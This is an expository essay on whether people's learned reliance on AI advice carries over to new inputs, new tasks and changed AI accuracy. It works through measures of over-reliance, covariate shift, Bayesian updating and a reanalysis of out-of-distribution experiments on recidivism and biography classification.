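# Does Learned Reliance on an AI Carry Over to New Inputs, New Tasks and Changed Accuracy?

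## Reliance learned from an AI's track record

People who take advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system mostly learn when to follow it by seeing which of its answers turn out to be right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the study of how people adjust their reliance to research on industrial automation, which sought to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. The same problem now comes up in medical diagnosis, policing and investment. What people learn this way may or may not still help them when the inputs, the task or the system's accuracy changes.

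Suppose a clerk in a benefits office gets new software that reads scanned application forms and marks each one complete or incomplete. For a week she checks every mark against the paper file. The software gets 188 of 200 forms right, and she notices that most of its errors involve a stamp covering the signature. She decides to check only stamped forms from then on. The following Monday, a branch office that never adopted the printed form starts sending in handwritten applications. The software marks these just as fast and in the same format, and nothing on the screen shows whether it is as accurate on them.

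### What a track record teaches

The clerk's *track record* with the software is the week of checked forms, in which she saw its answers and learned whether each was correct. From these she learned an average (it is right about 94% of the time) and a cue (watch for stamps). *Carry-over* is the effect of either on her beliefs or behaviour in a new setting, and it can help or harm. If the software reads handwriting badly, she will overestimate its accuracy on Monday by relying on the 94% average, but the stamp cue might still work.

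*Reliance* is the behaviour of following an AI's advice or handing it the decision, whereas *trust* is an attitude. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. For example, a clerk with 300 forms to clear before noon may follow software she distrusts. Studies often don't keep the two concepts separate. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), for instance, uses "overtrust" to mean agreement with wrong predictions, which is a behaviour.

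*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. How often people make these errors depends on two separate things. *Overall calibration* is the match between a person's belief about the AI's average accuracy and its true average accuracy. A person can be well calibrated overall and still have no *case-level discrimination*, which is the ability to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

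An example from Schoeffer and colleagues, scaled up to 100 cases, illustrates the gap. Each case is a yes-or-no question, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The AI answers 70 of the questions correctly. Anna and Ben both know this, and each follows the AI 70 times.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (70 cases) | 70 | 49 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (30 cases) | 0 | 21 |
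| Total times followed | 70 | 70 |
| Rejects the AI when it is wrong | 30 | 9 |
| Final decisions correct | 100 | 58 |

Anna spots every error. Ben cannot tell good advice from bad, so he follows 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and Ben follows a share *f* of its answers, he should expect to be right in *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) of cases. Here *a* and *f* are both 0.7, which gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Someone who followed 70 of 100 answers and rejected only correct ones would be right on 40.

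Ben's belief about the AI is perfectly accurate, but he would still do better to follow its every answer, which would get him to 70. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest thinking of over-reliance, in the aggregate, as following the AI more often than it is right. By that standard, Ben's best available policy counts as over-reliance, which is a reason to use the term carefully.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) uses the term differently again. It lists three criteria under which reliance may count as excessive: people accept suggestions more often than the system is accurate; they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones; or they accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right suggestions when they would have been wrong alone. Ben's reliance is not excessive by the first two criteria, though he followed 21 wrong answers.

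Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three competing schemes for classifying reliance. The schemes differ when a person's first answer is wrong, the AI's advice is also wrong, and the person sticks with the wrong answer. Ten of the studies count this as over-reliance, ten leave it out because nobody can say the AI caused the error, and two call it "detrimental reliance". So if over-reliance went up in one study and down in another, the two studies may only have counted it differently.

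### New to the AI and new to the person

Machine-learning researchers call an input *in-distribution* if it resembles the AI's training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending. If it was trained only on data about older defendants, younger defendants are out-of-distribution, and its accuracy on them may drop substantially.

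The label describes only the AI's history, so a case that is new to the model may be familiar to the person. A judge may have dealt with young defendants for years, for example, when the model has not. Liu and colleagues expected people to catch more of the AI's errors in such cases, because the patterns a model has learned may fail there while human knowledge still holds. Conversely, a newly appointed judge may find an older defendant's file baffling even though the model has seen thousands like it.

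Familiarity with the material also differs from familiarity with the AI's performance on it. The clerk has read handwriting all her life, but she has never seen this software read any. She can't tell whether the vendor trained it on a million handwritten forms. If it did, Monday's batch is new only compared with the cases she has seen the software handle. Different kinds of unfamiliarity can call for opposite adjustments in reliance, so an experiment on "unfamiliar inputs" needs to report whether the inputs were unlike the AI's training data, unlike anything the participants knew, or just unlike the cases on which participants had watched the AI work.

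A change of inputs is one of four changes that can occur between the time someone learns about an AI and the time they use what they learned. The AI's accuracy can also change, as when the vendor updates the clerk's software over a weekend. The task can change too, since the office might use the same software to draft letters to applicants. Finally, time can pass, and the clerk might return from three months' leave with only a vague memory of the stamps. Raees and Papangelis note that how reliance develops over time is still under-explored.

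The first two are easy to confuse, because new inputs can lower an AI's average accuracy without any change to the AI. The purest version of this is called *covariate shift*. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while P(y | x), the relation between an input and its correct answer, stays the same. For example, more of the forms are handwritten, but the criteria for a complete form haven't changed.

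### Why agreement is a poor measure

Counting how often people's answers match the AI's is an obvious but flawed way to measure reliance, because two competent judges often agree without consulting each other. Suppose the clerk working alone is right on 90% of printed forms, the software is also right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will give the same answer in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases even if she never looks at the screen.

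This matters more when inputs change. Suppose the software's accuracy falls to 60% on handwritten forms while hers stays at 90%. Their agreement then drops to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. An observer might conclude that she had sensibly become more cautious with unfamiliar material, but she didn't rely on the software at all before or after the change.

When an experiment shows the problem and the AI's advice together, a person's answer may match the AI's because they took the advice or because they had already reached the same answer. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this a fundamental ambiguity of such experiments. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) separates the AI's prediction from the advice that participants actually saw. The distinction matters because, when participants could choose whether to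 see the advice, they asked for it on only about 27% of trials, so any match with the AI on the other trials came from their own judgment.

One remedy is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes every case where the first answer and the advice match, on the grounds that such cases reveal nothing about reliance. In a yes-or-no task, this leaves cases where either the first answer or the advice is right, and the person either switches to the advice or keeps their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect a first answer in this way. However, people may anchor on their first answer, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues observe, many real workplaces never collect an independent one.

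The other remedy is a comparison group that works without the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use one where first answers are missing. For each case, they take the share of unaided people who disagree with the AI, then calculate how much of that disagreement disappears among people who see the advice. If 40% disagree without the advice and 30% with it, a quarter of those who could have switched did so. The result is a rate for the group, from which little can be learned about any one member. The method also counts movement away from the AI as zero, which hides any backlash.

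Tejeda and colleagues estimate each participant's reliance on the AI by having them work both with and without its help. If a person is right with probability *p* when working alone, and switches to the AI's answer with probability *s* when it differs from their own, then with correct advice they are right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% alone to 80% with correct advice, *s* is one half. Their full model also lets *s* vary with the person's confidence and the AI's, and its estimates closely tracked the switching they observed directly in a separate experiment.

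Researchers can use such rates to separate willingness to follow advice from skill at judging it. Berger and colleagues do this with two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell signals from noise. H is the rate at which people accept correct opposing advice, and F is the rate at which they accept wrong opposing advice. Skill is measured by discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and willingness by response bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Across their ten datasets, H was 34% and F about 20%. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, where zero is guessing, and a c of roughly 0.6, which is a clear lean towards rejecting advice.

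### Following too often and following in the wrong places

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much a given weakness reduces performance, which neither d′ nor c shows. The paper starts from a contradiction in the literature. When a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural diagnosis is under-reliance, but researchers who examined the errors in such studies often found that most came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

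To solve this, they first define a person's *reliance level* more strictly, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is the one an ideally rational decision-maker would show on the same cases with the same information. Over-reliance and under-reliance are levels above and below it, so in this framework the terms describe an overall rate, not single decisions.

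Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on 60, and both are right on 46 of those. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right 24 times and the person 16 times. Suppose, generously, that a perfect reader of each case could tell which of the two was right. The person follows the AI in 26 of the 40 disagreements, but the AI is right in only 17 of those 26.

| Quantity | What it represents | Correct out of 100 |
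|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always following the better of the two, here the AI | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | Choosing perfectly in every disagreement | 86 |
| Best score at this person's reliance level | Following the AI 26 times, in the best possible places | 84 |
| Actual performance | Following it 26 times, 17 of them correctly | 70 |

Combining the person and the AI can add at most 16 points, the gap between baseline and benchmark. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two losses, each expressed as a fraction of those 16 points. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and is one eighth here ((86 − 84)/16). *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases, and is seven eighths ((84 − 70)/16). This person over-relies on the AI, at a rate of 65% when 60% is appropriate, but correcting that alone would recover very little.

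The pattern also appears in experimental data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People relied on the AI more than was appropriate, but nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should and shouldn't have followed it. The main calculation overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because every question is unique and the ideal decision-maker in effect knows each outcome. The conclusion held when Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together.

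The framework also distinguishes a *prior belief* about the AI's accuracy, held before looking at the case, from a *posterior belief*, formed after seeing it. The clerk's prior is 94%, and a stamp across the signature gives her a lower posterior. Handwritten forms can make both beliefs wrong. If the software is less accurate on these forms, her 94% is outdated and she follows the software too often. If a stamp no longer signals a likely error, she checks the wrong forms. The appropriate level of reliance also changes, so she could become over-reliant by following the software at the same rate as last week.

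This accounting assumes a choice between two recommendations, so it fits poorly where people can choose a value in between, as with a price or a dosage. Discrimination loss also combines misjudging the AI with misjudging oneself, which call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues concede that, in practice, whatever reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection, arguing that the framework works only once the decision problem is settled, with known options and an agreed way to score the result. Their counterexample is a hiker at a fork in the fog who follows a correct recommendation of the shorter path, finds no shelter on it from a storm, slips and is hurt. They conclude that accuracy was the wrong thing to ask about. The objection also applies to track records, because building one requires finding out which answers were right. The clerk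 can do that by opening the paper file, but the hiker will never learn how the other path would have gone.

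## When past accuracy is evidence about new cases

The clerk's 94% is an average over the forms that arrived that week. Let *r*(*x*) be the chance that the AI is correct on input *x*. Overall accuracy is the average of *r*(*x*) over the inputs that arrive, so common kinds of input count for more than rare ones. Suppose 20 of her 200 forms had a stamp over the signature, and the software got 11 of those right and 177 of the other 180. It was right on 55% of stamped forms and 98% of the rest, and its overall accuracy was 94% only because few forms were stamped.

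### Changes in the mix and changes in r(x)

Under covariate shift, that average changes because the mix of inputs changes, while *r*(*x*) stays the same for each input. If a branch office stamps half of its forms, the software will be right on about 77% of all its forms. A change in the AI or in the world can also move the average by changing *r*(*x*). For example, the vendor might release an update that reads through stamps, or the office might start to require a second signature, so that forms the software rightly passed last week are now incomplete.

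Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in an algorithm's average error into these two parts. In terms of accuracy, with 0 for the old setting, 1 for the new one and E for an average over a setting's inputs, the split is:

change in accuracy = (E₁[*r*₀] − E₀[*r*₀]) + E₁[*r*₁ − *r*₀]

The bracket applies the old *r*(*x*) to the new inputs. The last term measures how far *r*(*x*) has moved on them.

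Either part can be much larger for some inputs than for others. Singh and colleagues trained a model at an academic hospital to predict which patients would have an unplanned readmission, then applied it at a hospital serving a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If that group was about as large at the old hospital, it accounts for the whole average fall, and a doctor who mostly saw other patients might not have noticed the fall. Much of the problem came from a count of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently.

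Whether *r*(*x*) has changed also depends on how finely one describes *x*. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. People with the same recorded features had different chances of employment in the two states, so *r*(*x*) had changed. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Much of the change in *r*(*x*) therefore came from a difference in education levels, which the first model had no data on. The clerk has the same problem when forms differ in ways she hasn't noticed.

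*r*(*x*) can also change when an outcome becomes more or less common. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. An AI that diagnoses flu from fever and cough will be right more often in January, when flu is more common, than in July, even for patients with identical symptoms.

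When only the mix of inputs has changed, a person can reuse the old record by reweighting it. The 77% for the branch office, for example, is half of 55% plus half of 98%. Reweighting fails for kinds of input that the record doesn't contain, because there are no cases to reweight. For this reason, Cai and colleagues compare an AI's performance in two settings only on inputs common to both. In their tests on models that predict employment, reweighting training data that had too many people aged 25 or under raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. But when the training data had nobody over 25, the model needed new data from older people.

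The clerk's record has no handwritten forms, so she has to assume something about how well the software reads handwriting compared with print.

### The same AI at two mixes

Suppose a person uses an AI that is right on 95% of familiar inputs (those similar to cases they have seen it handle) and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Without the AI, the person is right on 75% of each kind.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Person alone | Always follows the AI | Follows it only on familiar inputs |
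|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 75% | 91.5% | 93% |
| 80% of cases | 75% | 67% | 79% |

If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, always following the AI gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% accuracy. Following it only on familiar inputs adds just 1.5 correct decisions per 100, so the person has little reason to learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and only ten unfamiliar cases in every hundred to learn from. If 80% of inputs are unfamiliar, always following the AI is worse than having no AI, as it is whenever the share exceeds about 57%.

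*r*(*x*) is the same in both rows. Someone who had learned that the AI is right 91.5% of the time would now overestimate its accuracy by 24.5 points. If they had instead learned where to follow it, they would not need to revise what they had learned, although they would now follow it in 20% of cases rather than 90%.

That knowledge can lower accuracy if *r*(*x*) changes. Suppose 10% of inputs are again unfamiliar, but an update leaves the AI right on 70% of familiar inputs and 90% of unfamiliar ones. Following the AI only on familiar inputs now gives 70.5% accuracy, which is worse than always following it (72%) or working alone (75%). The best policy is now to follow it only on unfamiliar inputs, which gives 76.5%.

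### Four things a person may have learned

From an AI's track record, users can learn its overall accuracy, where its errors occur, how to interpret some cue, or a habit of checking. These should not all remain useful after the same changes in inputs, task or accuracy.

| What the person learned | If only the mix changes | If *r*(*x*) changes |
|---|---|---|
| An overall rate | Fails, unless *r*(*x*) is much the same everywhere | Fails, unless gains and losses cancel |
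| A map of errors | Holds for kinds of input in the record | Fails wherever *r*(*x*) has moved |
| How to read a cue | Holds if the cue reflects the difference between inputs | Holds if the cue moves with *r*(*x*) |
| A habit of checking | Holds | Holds while the person can still find the right answer |

The overall rate is the most likely to become wrong because it depends on both the mix and *r*(*x*), but it can also stay nearly right by chance. Singh and colleagues imagine an algorithm that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, a difference that may not matter clinically, while its accuracy for some group of patients has dropped enough to do harm. The overall rate a doctor learned at the first hospital would still be nearly right at the second, but a map learned at the first would be badly wrong.

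A map doesn't depend on the mix of cases, which is its great advantage over a rate, but its usefulness depends on which features it includes. The clerk's map includes stamps but not handwriting, so her record is consistent with more than one prediction about handwritten forms. She will expect 98% accuracy if she thinks of them as "unstamped", but something closer to 55% if she thinks of them as "hard to read".

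A cue is something a person can observe in each case, such as the *stated confidence* some systems display with an answer, which is the AI's own estimate of the probability that it is correct. Learning to interpret a cue is different from learning an accuracy rate. *Learning to Trust* (2026), a study of how people adjust to such displays, models each participant with an intercept for baseline trust in the AI and a slope for sensitivity to its stated confidence, both of which change with feedback. A person could end up with high trust and no sensitivity, or with low trust and high sensitivity.

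In principle, a cue can help with inputs that no map covers. If the clerk's software displayed low confidence on handwriting and its confidence had been a good guide on print, she would have some reason for caution before seeing any results. But one value of a cue covers many different inputs, so its meaning can change with the mix of inputs even when *r*(*x*) stays the same. Suppose the AI in the worked example displays 90% on everything. That figure is about right when 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, since the AI is then correct 91.5% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 67% when 80% are unfamiliar.

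Cai and colleagues found a technical counterpart in satellite image classification. One training method makes a model's representations of old and new images hard to tell apart. It reduced the losses from unfamiliar-looking images but increased the losses from images that the model represented similarly but that had different correct answers. Overall, it did not improve performance on the new images.

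A habit of checking the AI's answers carries over best because it doesn't depend on any belief about *r*(*x*). Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is now labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". Nobody could detect the switch by studying the pictures, but comparing a few answers with the new labels would reveal it. Checking also finds errors more often when the AI is less accurate. On average, a person makes 20 checks for each error found at 95% accuracy, but only two or three at 60%.

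The clerk's rule about stamped forms is a map, though, and it would let every unstamped handwritten form through unchecked. A real habit of checking would be to open the paper file for a few forms of every kind. Even that habit would fail if the office switched the software to drafting letters, because a letter would have no paper file to compare it with.

### Belief as a count of cases

Once a person sees results on the new inputs, they have to combine them with the old record. The standard tool for this is the Beta-binomial model, which represents a belief about accuracy as a number of imagined past cases, *a* correct and *b* wrong. The expected accuracy is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The larger the total, *a* + *b*, the more firmly the person holds the belief. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, a tutorial for trial designers, calls this total the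 prior effective sample size. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call it "stickiness".

Updating is just counting. If the prior belief is *p*₀, its effective sample size is *S*, and the person then sees *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the posterior belief is:

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose a person has seen an AI get 90 of 100 cases right, and then 12 of 20 on new inputs. Pooling all the cases gives an estimated accuracy of 102/120, or 85%. Counting the old record as only 10 cases gives (9 + 12)/30, or 70%. Ignoring the old record gives 12/20, or 60%.

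A person who is right 75% of the time alone should follow the AI on the new inputs if its estimated accuracy there is 85%, but not if it is 70%. The estimate equals the person's own accuracy when the old record counts as 20 cases, since (18 + 12)/40 is 75%. Two people could therefore see the same 120 answers, calculate correctly and still reach opposite decisions about following the AI, because they disagree about how relevant the first 100 answers are.

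Full pooling assumes that the AI is equally accurate on old and new inputs, and the data here are evidence against that. An AI that was still right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer out of 20 right only about four times in 10,000. The pooled estimate also implies less uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 8 for the discounted estimate.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have results from an earlier trial. One method, the power prior, gives the old data a weight between zero and one. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that, for a record of successes and failures, this means multiplying both counts by the weight. A weight of 0.1 turns 90 successes and 10 failures into 9 and 1. According to the tutorial for trial designers, a favourable prior can mask unfavourable new results.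 In one of its examples, the prior is worth 50 imagined patients, only one of whom had an adverse event, and it gives a device safety trial a 99.1% chance of success before anyone enrols.

Researchers can estimate a person's *S* by asking how accurate they would think the AI is after one more correct answer and after one more wrong answer. In the model, the gap between the two replies is 1/(*S* + 1). Someone who now thinks the AI is 80% accurate, and would move to 82% after a correct answer or 72% after a wrong one, has an *S* of 9. Biswas and colleagues asked 240 people these questions before each of three tasks. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and could use the estimated *S* in 440 of the 720 cases. The model is therefore better as a standard for what people should conclude than as a description of how they think.

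### Should a rational person start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They assumed that a rational person's belief at the start of a new task would not depend on their belief at the end of the last one. Participants carried over 3 to 4 points for every 10, and the paper treats this as a failure of rationality.

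Full resetting is rational if an AI's accuracy on one task doesn't predict its accuracy on the next. That was true in the experiment, where a script fixed the AI at 30% correct on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images, regardless of the order of the tasks. But the participants hadn't seen the script, so they had to rely on what they knew of AI systems in general, and systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

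The evidence for this comes from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found a positive correlation between every pair of the twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard, averaging 0.79. Four of the twelve stand in for paid professional work and multi-step tool use. When Zhu predicted a model's score on each of these four from the average of its other eleven scores, that average accounted for about 77% of the variation.

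Given these correlations, people should carry over how far an AI stands above or below the average for a task, rather than its accuracy, because some tasks are harder for every AI. Suppose AI systems average 80% on one task and 50% on another, with the same spread on both and a correlation of 0.7. A person who has come to believe that a particular AI is right 90% of the time on the easier task should expect 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 57% on the harder one. They would expect 50% if they ignored what they had learned about the AI, and 90% if they assumed its accuracy would stay the same.

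If accuracy varies by the same amount on both tasks, the rational amount of carry-over equals the correlation between accuracy on one and accuracy on the other. Carrying over 3 points in 10 would be correct for a person with good reason to think the tasks are loosely related, but too little for someone with good reason to think they are closely related. A slope above zero therefore doesn't show that a person is irrational unless we know what the slope should have been.

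Benchmark correlations may overstate how well an AI's accuracy on one task predicts its accuracy on another for a particular user. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. A user who knows that their AI is recent has already accounted for part of this effect. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the share of common variation due to the largest single factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, the size of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall.

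Models also specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number for each model predicts scores well, but notes that one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at tasks involving images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, smaller pattern, in which strength at tasks that require acting over many steps is combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. The pattern is named after Anthropic's Claude models. Someone moving between those areas should carry over less of the reliance they learned in the first.

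For new inputs within one task, how much to discount the AI's past record depends on how much its accuracy tends to differ between settings. A Beta belief with mean *p* and effective sample size *S* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/(*S* + 1). After the record of 90 out of 100, the standard deviation for the AI's old accuracy is about 3 points, but its accuracy on the new inputs may differ. If such differences have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, the combined uncertainty is the same as from a record of 10 cases. In the earlier example, a person who expects differences of that size should therefore estimate 70%, and one who is sure there are none should estimate 85%. The break-even weight of 20 cases corresponds to differences with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

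This calculation assumes that the new inputs are equally likely to be easier or harder. Someone who expects them to be harder should also start from a figure below 90%.

A longer record in the old setting would hardly help. If differences between settings run to 8.5 points, even 10,000 old cases with the same 90% success rate should count as only about 11 cases on the new inputs. A person also cannot estimate the size of those differences from one setting, however many cases they see there, and needs to have watched AI systems work in several settings.

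## Reliance on inputs unlike those people learned on

Most users of an AI have seen it work in only one setting, so they have little basis for discounting its record when a new kind of input arrives. Two experiments published in 2021 tested what people do in this position, and their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that in two of three tasks, people agreed with the AI less often on inputs unlike its training data. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that Chiang and Yin's study of covariate shift, *You’d Better Stop!*, found that people relied on the AI more on such inputs, where it performed worse.

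### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

In earlier experiments, researchers usually split a dataset at random, trained the AI on one part and tested people on the other. Liu and colleagues objected that the test cases then resemble the training data, which makes the AI look better than it otherwise would and leaves people little to add. They therefore excluded one kind of case from each model's training.

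Participants made predictions using three datasets. For ICPSR, a dataset of people arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009, they predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. For COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For the third dataset, they read a short biography from the web and chose the person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The ICPSR model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out-of-distribution.

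Liu and colleagues chose these dividing lines to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, and then used whichever of five random samples of cases had the largest drop. An ordinary change of inputs would probably reduce accuracy less. When they divided the ICPSR defendants by gender instead, the AI's accuracy differed by only about one point between the two kinds of case. An AI isn't always much less accurate on inputs unlike its training data, so a person who distrusted it on every new kind of input would often be mistaken.

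Each task had 1,296 participants from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, divided equally among six groups. One group practised on two examples and worked without any AI. The other five practised on five or six examples. For each example, they saw the AI's prediction with the important features highlighted, gave their own answer and then learned the true one. Everyone then judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. Three of the five AI groups could see the AI's predictions during this test, and the other two had seen them only in practice.

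| Task | AI, in-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution | People alone, in-distribution | People alone, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| COMPAS | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Biographies | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues balanced the outcomes in the two recidivism tasks, so guessing would score 50%, and the AI did not do much better than that on younger defendants. People working alone also did about five points worse on younger defendants than on older ones. The AI's training data cannot explain why people did worse, so younger defendants may simply be harder to predict. On short biographies, by contrast, people did about five points better than on long ones, while the AI did worse.

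The AI's advantage over people shrank in every task, from 7.5 points to slightly below zero in ICPSR, from 5.5 to 1.6 in COMPAS and from 20.6 to 8.2 in the biographies. Someone who knew these figures would have had good reason to rely on the AI less for younger defendants. The case for following it was also weaker for short biographies than for long ones, but people would still have done better by always following the AI than by always using their own judgment.

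People who worked with the AI did worse than the AI alone on in-distribution cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on out-of-distribution cases, and in recidivism prediction it was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues point out that the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that people behaved differently, since it would also narrow if people stayed the same and the AI got worse. They therefore examined people's agreement with the AI.

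### Agreement on the new inputs

In the two recidivism tasks, people's answers matched the AI's about 10 percentage points less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Agreement with the AI's wrong predictions was also lower for younger defendants, significantly in all six ICPSR groups and in three of the six COMPAS groups. In the biographies, agreement was generally higher on short texts, but the difference was always under four points, usually under two, and significant in only one group.

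Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the AI was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. If so, people responded sensibly to new inputs with almost no track record to go on. But one of the six groups never saw a prediction, and its agreement with the AI fell too.

| AI's predictions in practice | AI's predictions in the test | Significant fall in ICPSR | Significant fall in COMPAS |
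|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes | Yes |
| With static explanations | None | Yes | Yes |
| With interactive explanations | None | Yes | Yes |
| With static explanations | With static explanations | Yes | No |
| With interactive explanations | With static explanations | Yes | No |
| With interactive explanations | With interactive explanations | Yes | Yes |

The interactive explanations let people edit a case, for example by changing a defendant's age, and see whether the AI's prediction changed. These explanations did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions.

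In the group without any AI, agreement with the AI fell partly because accuracy was lower, as with the clerk and the handwritten forms. If the errors of the AI and an unaided person in ICPSR were unrelated, the two would agree on 54% of older defendants and 51% of younger ones, which accounts for about three points of the fall.

The rest probably comes from a change in how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's. The overlap was large for older defendants. Unaided people did not match the AI's correct predictions significantly more often than its wrong ones. They would have done so if the errors were unrelated. If they matched both at the same rate, *m*, they would be right whenever they matched a correct prediction or departed from a wrong one, so their accuracy would be 0.684*m* + 0.316(1 − *m*). Setting this equal to 60.9% gives an *m* of about 80%, which is how often these people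 would have given the AI's answer without seeing it.

The participants and the AI had the same seven facts about each defendant. Participants who had practised with the ICPSR model mostly named as important the facts most closely correlated with the outcomes, namely earlier failures to appear in court, arrests and convictions. If a person and an AI both rely on the same facts, they will often be wrong about the same defendants.

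If the unaided group's agreement fell by the typical ten points, to 70%, on younger defendants, its accuracy of 55.9% would imply that it matched 74% of the AI's correct predictions and 66% of its wrong ones. Its agreement with wrong predictions would have dropped from 80% to 66%, even though the group had no AI to trust.

### Did reliance change at all?

To tell whether people are rejecting the AI's advice, one has to compare people who saw its predictions with people who didn't, on the same kind of input. The COMPAS results give some evidence. Agreement with the AI's predictions fell significantly in all three groups that saw no predictions during the test, but in only one of the three that did. Agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three groups, two of which saw no predictions. If people had been rejecting the AI's advice about younger defendants, agreement should have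 fallen mainly in the groups that received advice.

People's own judgments may have moved away from the AI's on younger defendants, and seeing its predictions may have pulled them back. This is only suggestive, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. But it does not fit the idea that people had become warier of the AI.

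Agreement with the AI can also fall while reliance on it stays the same. Suppose that unaided people agree with the AI on 80% of older defendants and 70% of younger ones, and that people who see its predictions switch to the AI's answer in a quarter of the cases where they would have disagreed, whatever the defendant's age. They then agree with the AI on 85% of older defendants and 77.5% of younger ones, a drop of 7.5 points with no change in their willingness to follow it.

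Liu and colleagues' comparisons within out-of-distribution cases are more informative about reliance. In ICPSR, all three groups that saw the AI's predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than the group with no AI did. The pattern was the same in the biographies and similar in COMPAS. People therefore still followed the AI on inputs it had not been trained for, and sometimes made mistakes as a result. In recidivism prediction, seeing the predictions did not significantly change people's accuracy on in-distribution or out-of-distribution cases. For the biographies, it generally improved accuracy, even on short texts, as one would expect when the AI was still right more often than the people it advised.

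One result suggests a real decline in reliance. In ICPSR, every group except the one that never saw the AI agreed significantly less with the AI's *correct* predictions for younger defendants, so exposure to the AI seems to have made some difference. However, the drop also appeared in the two groups that saw predictions only in practice and had none to accept or reject in the test. They may have been applying patterns they had learned from the AI, which led them to different answers from the AI's on younger defendants.

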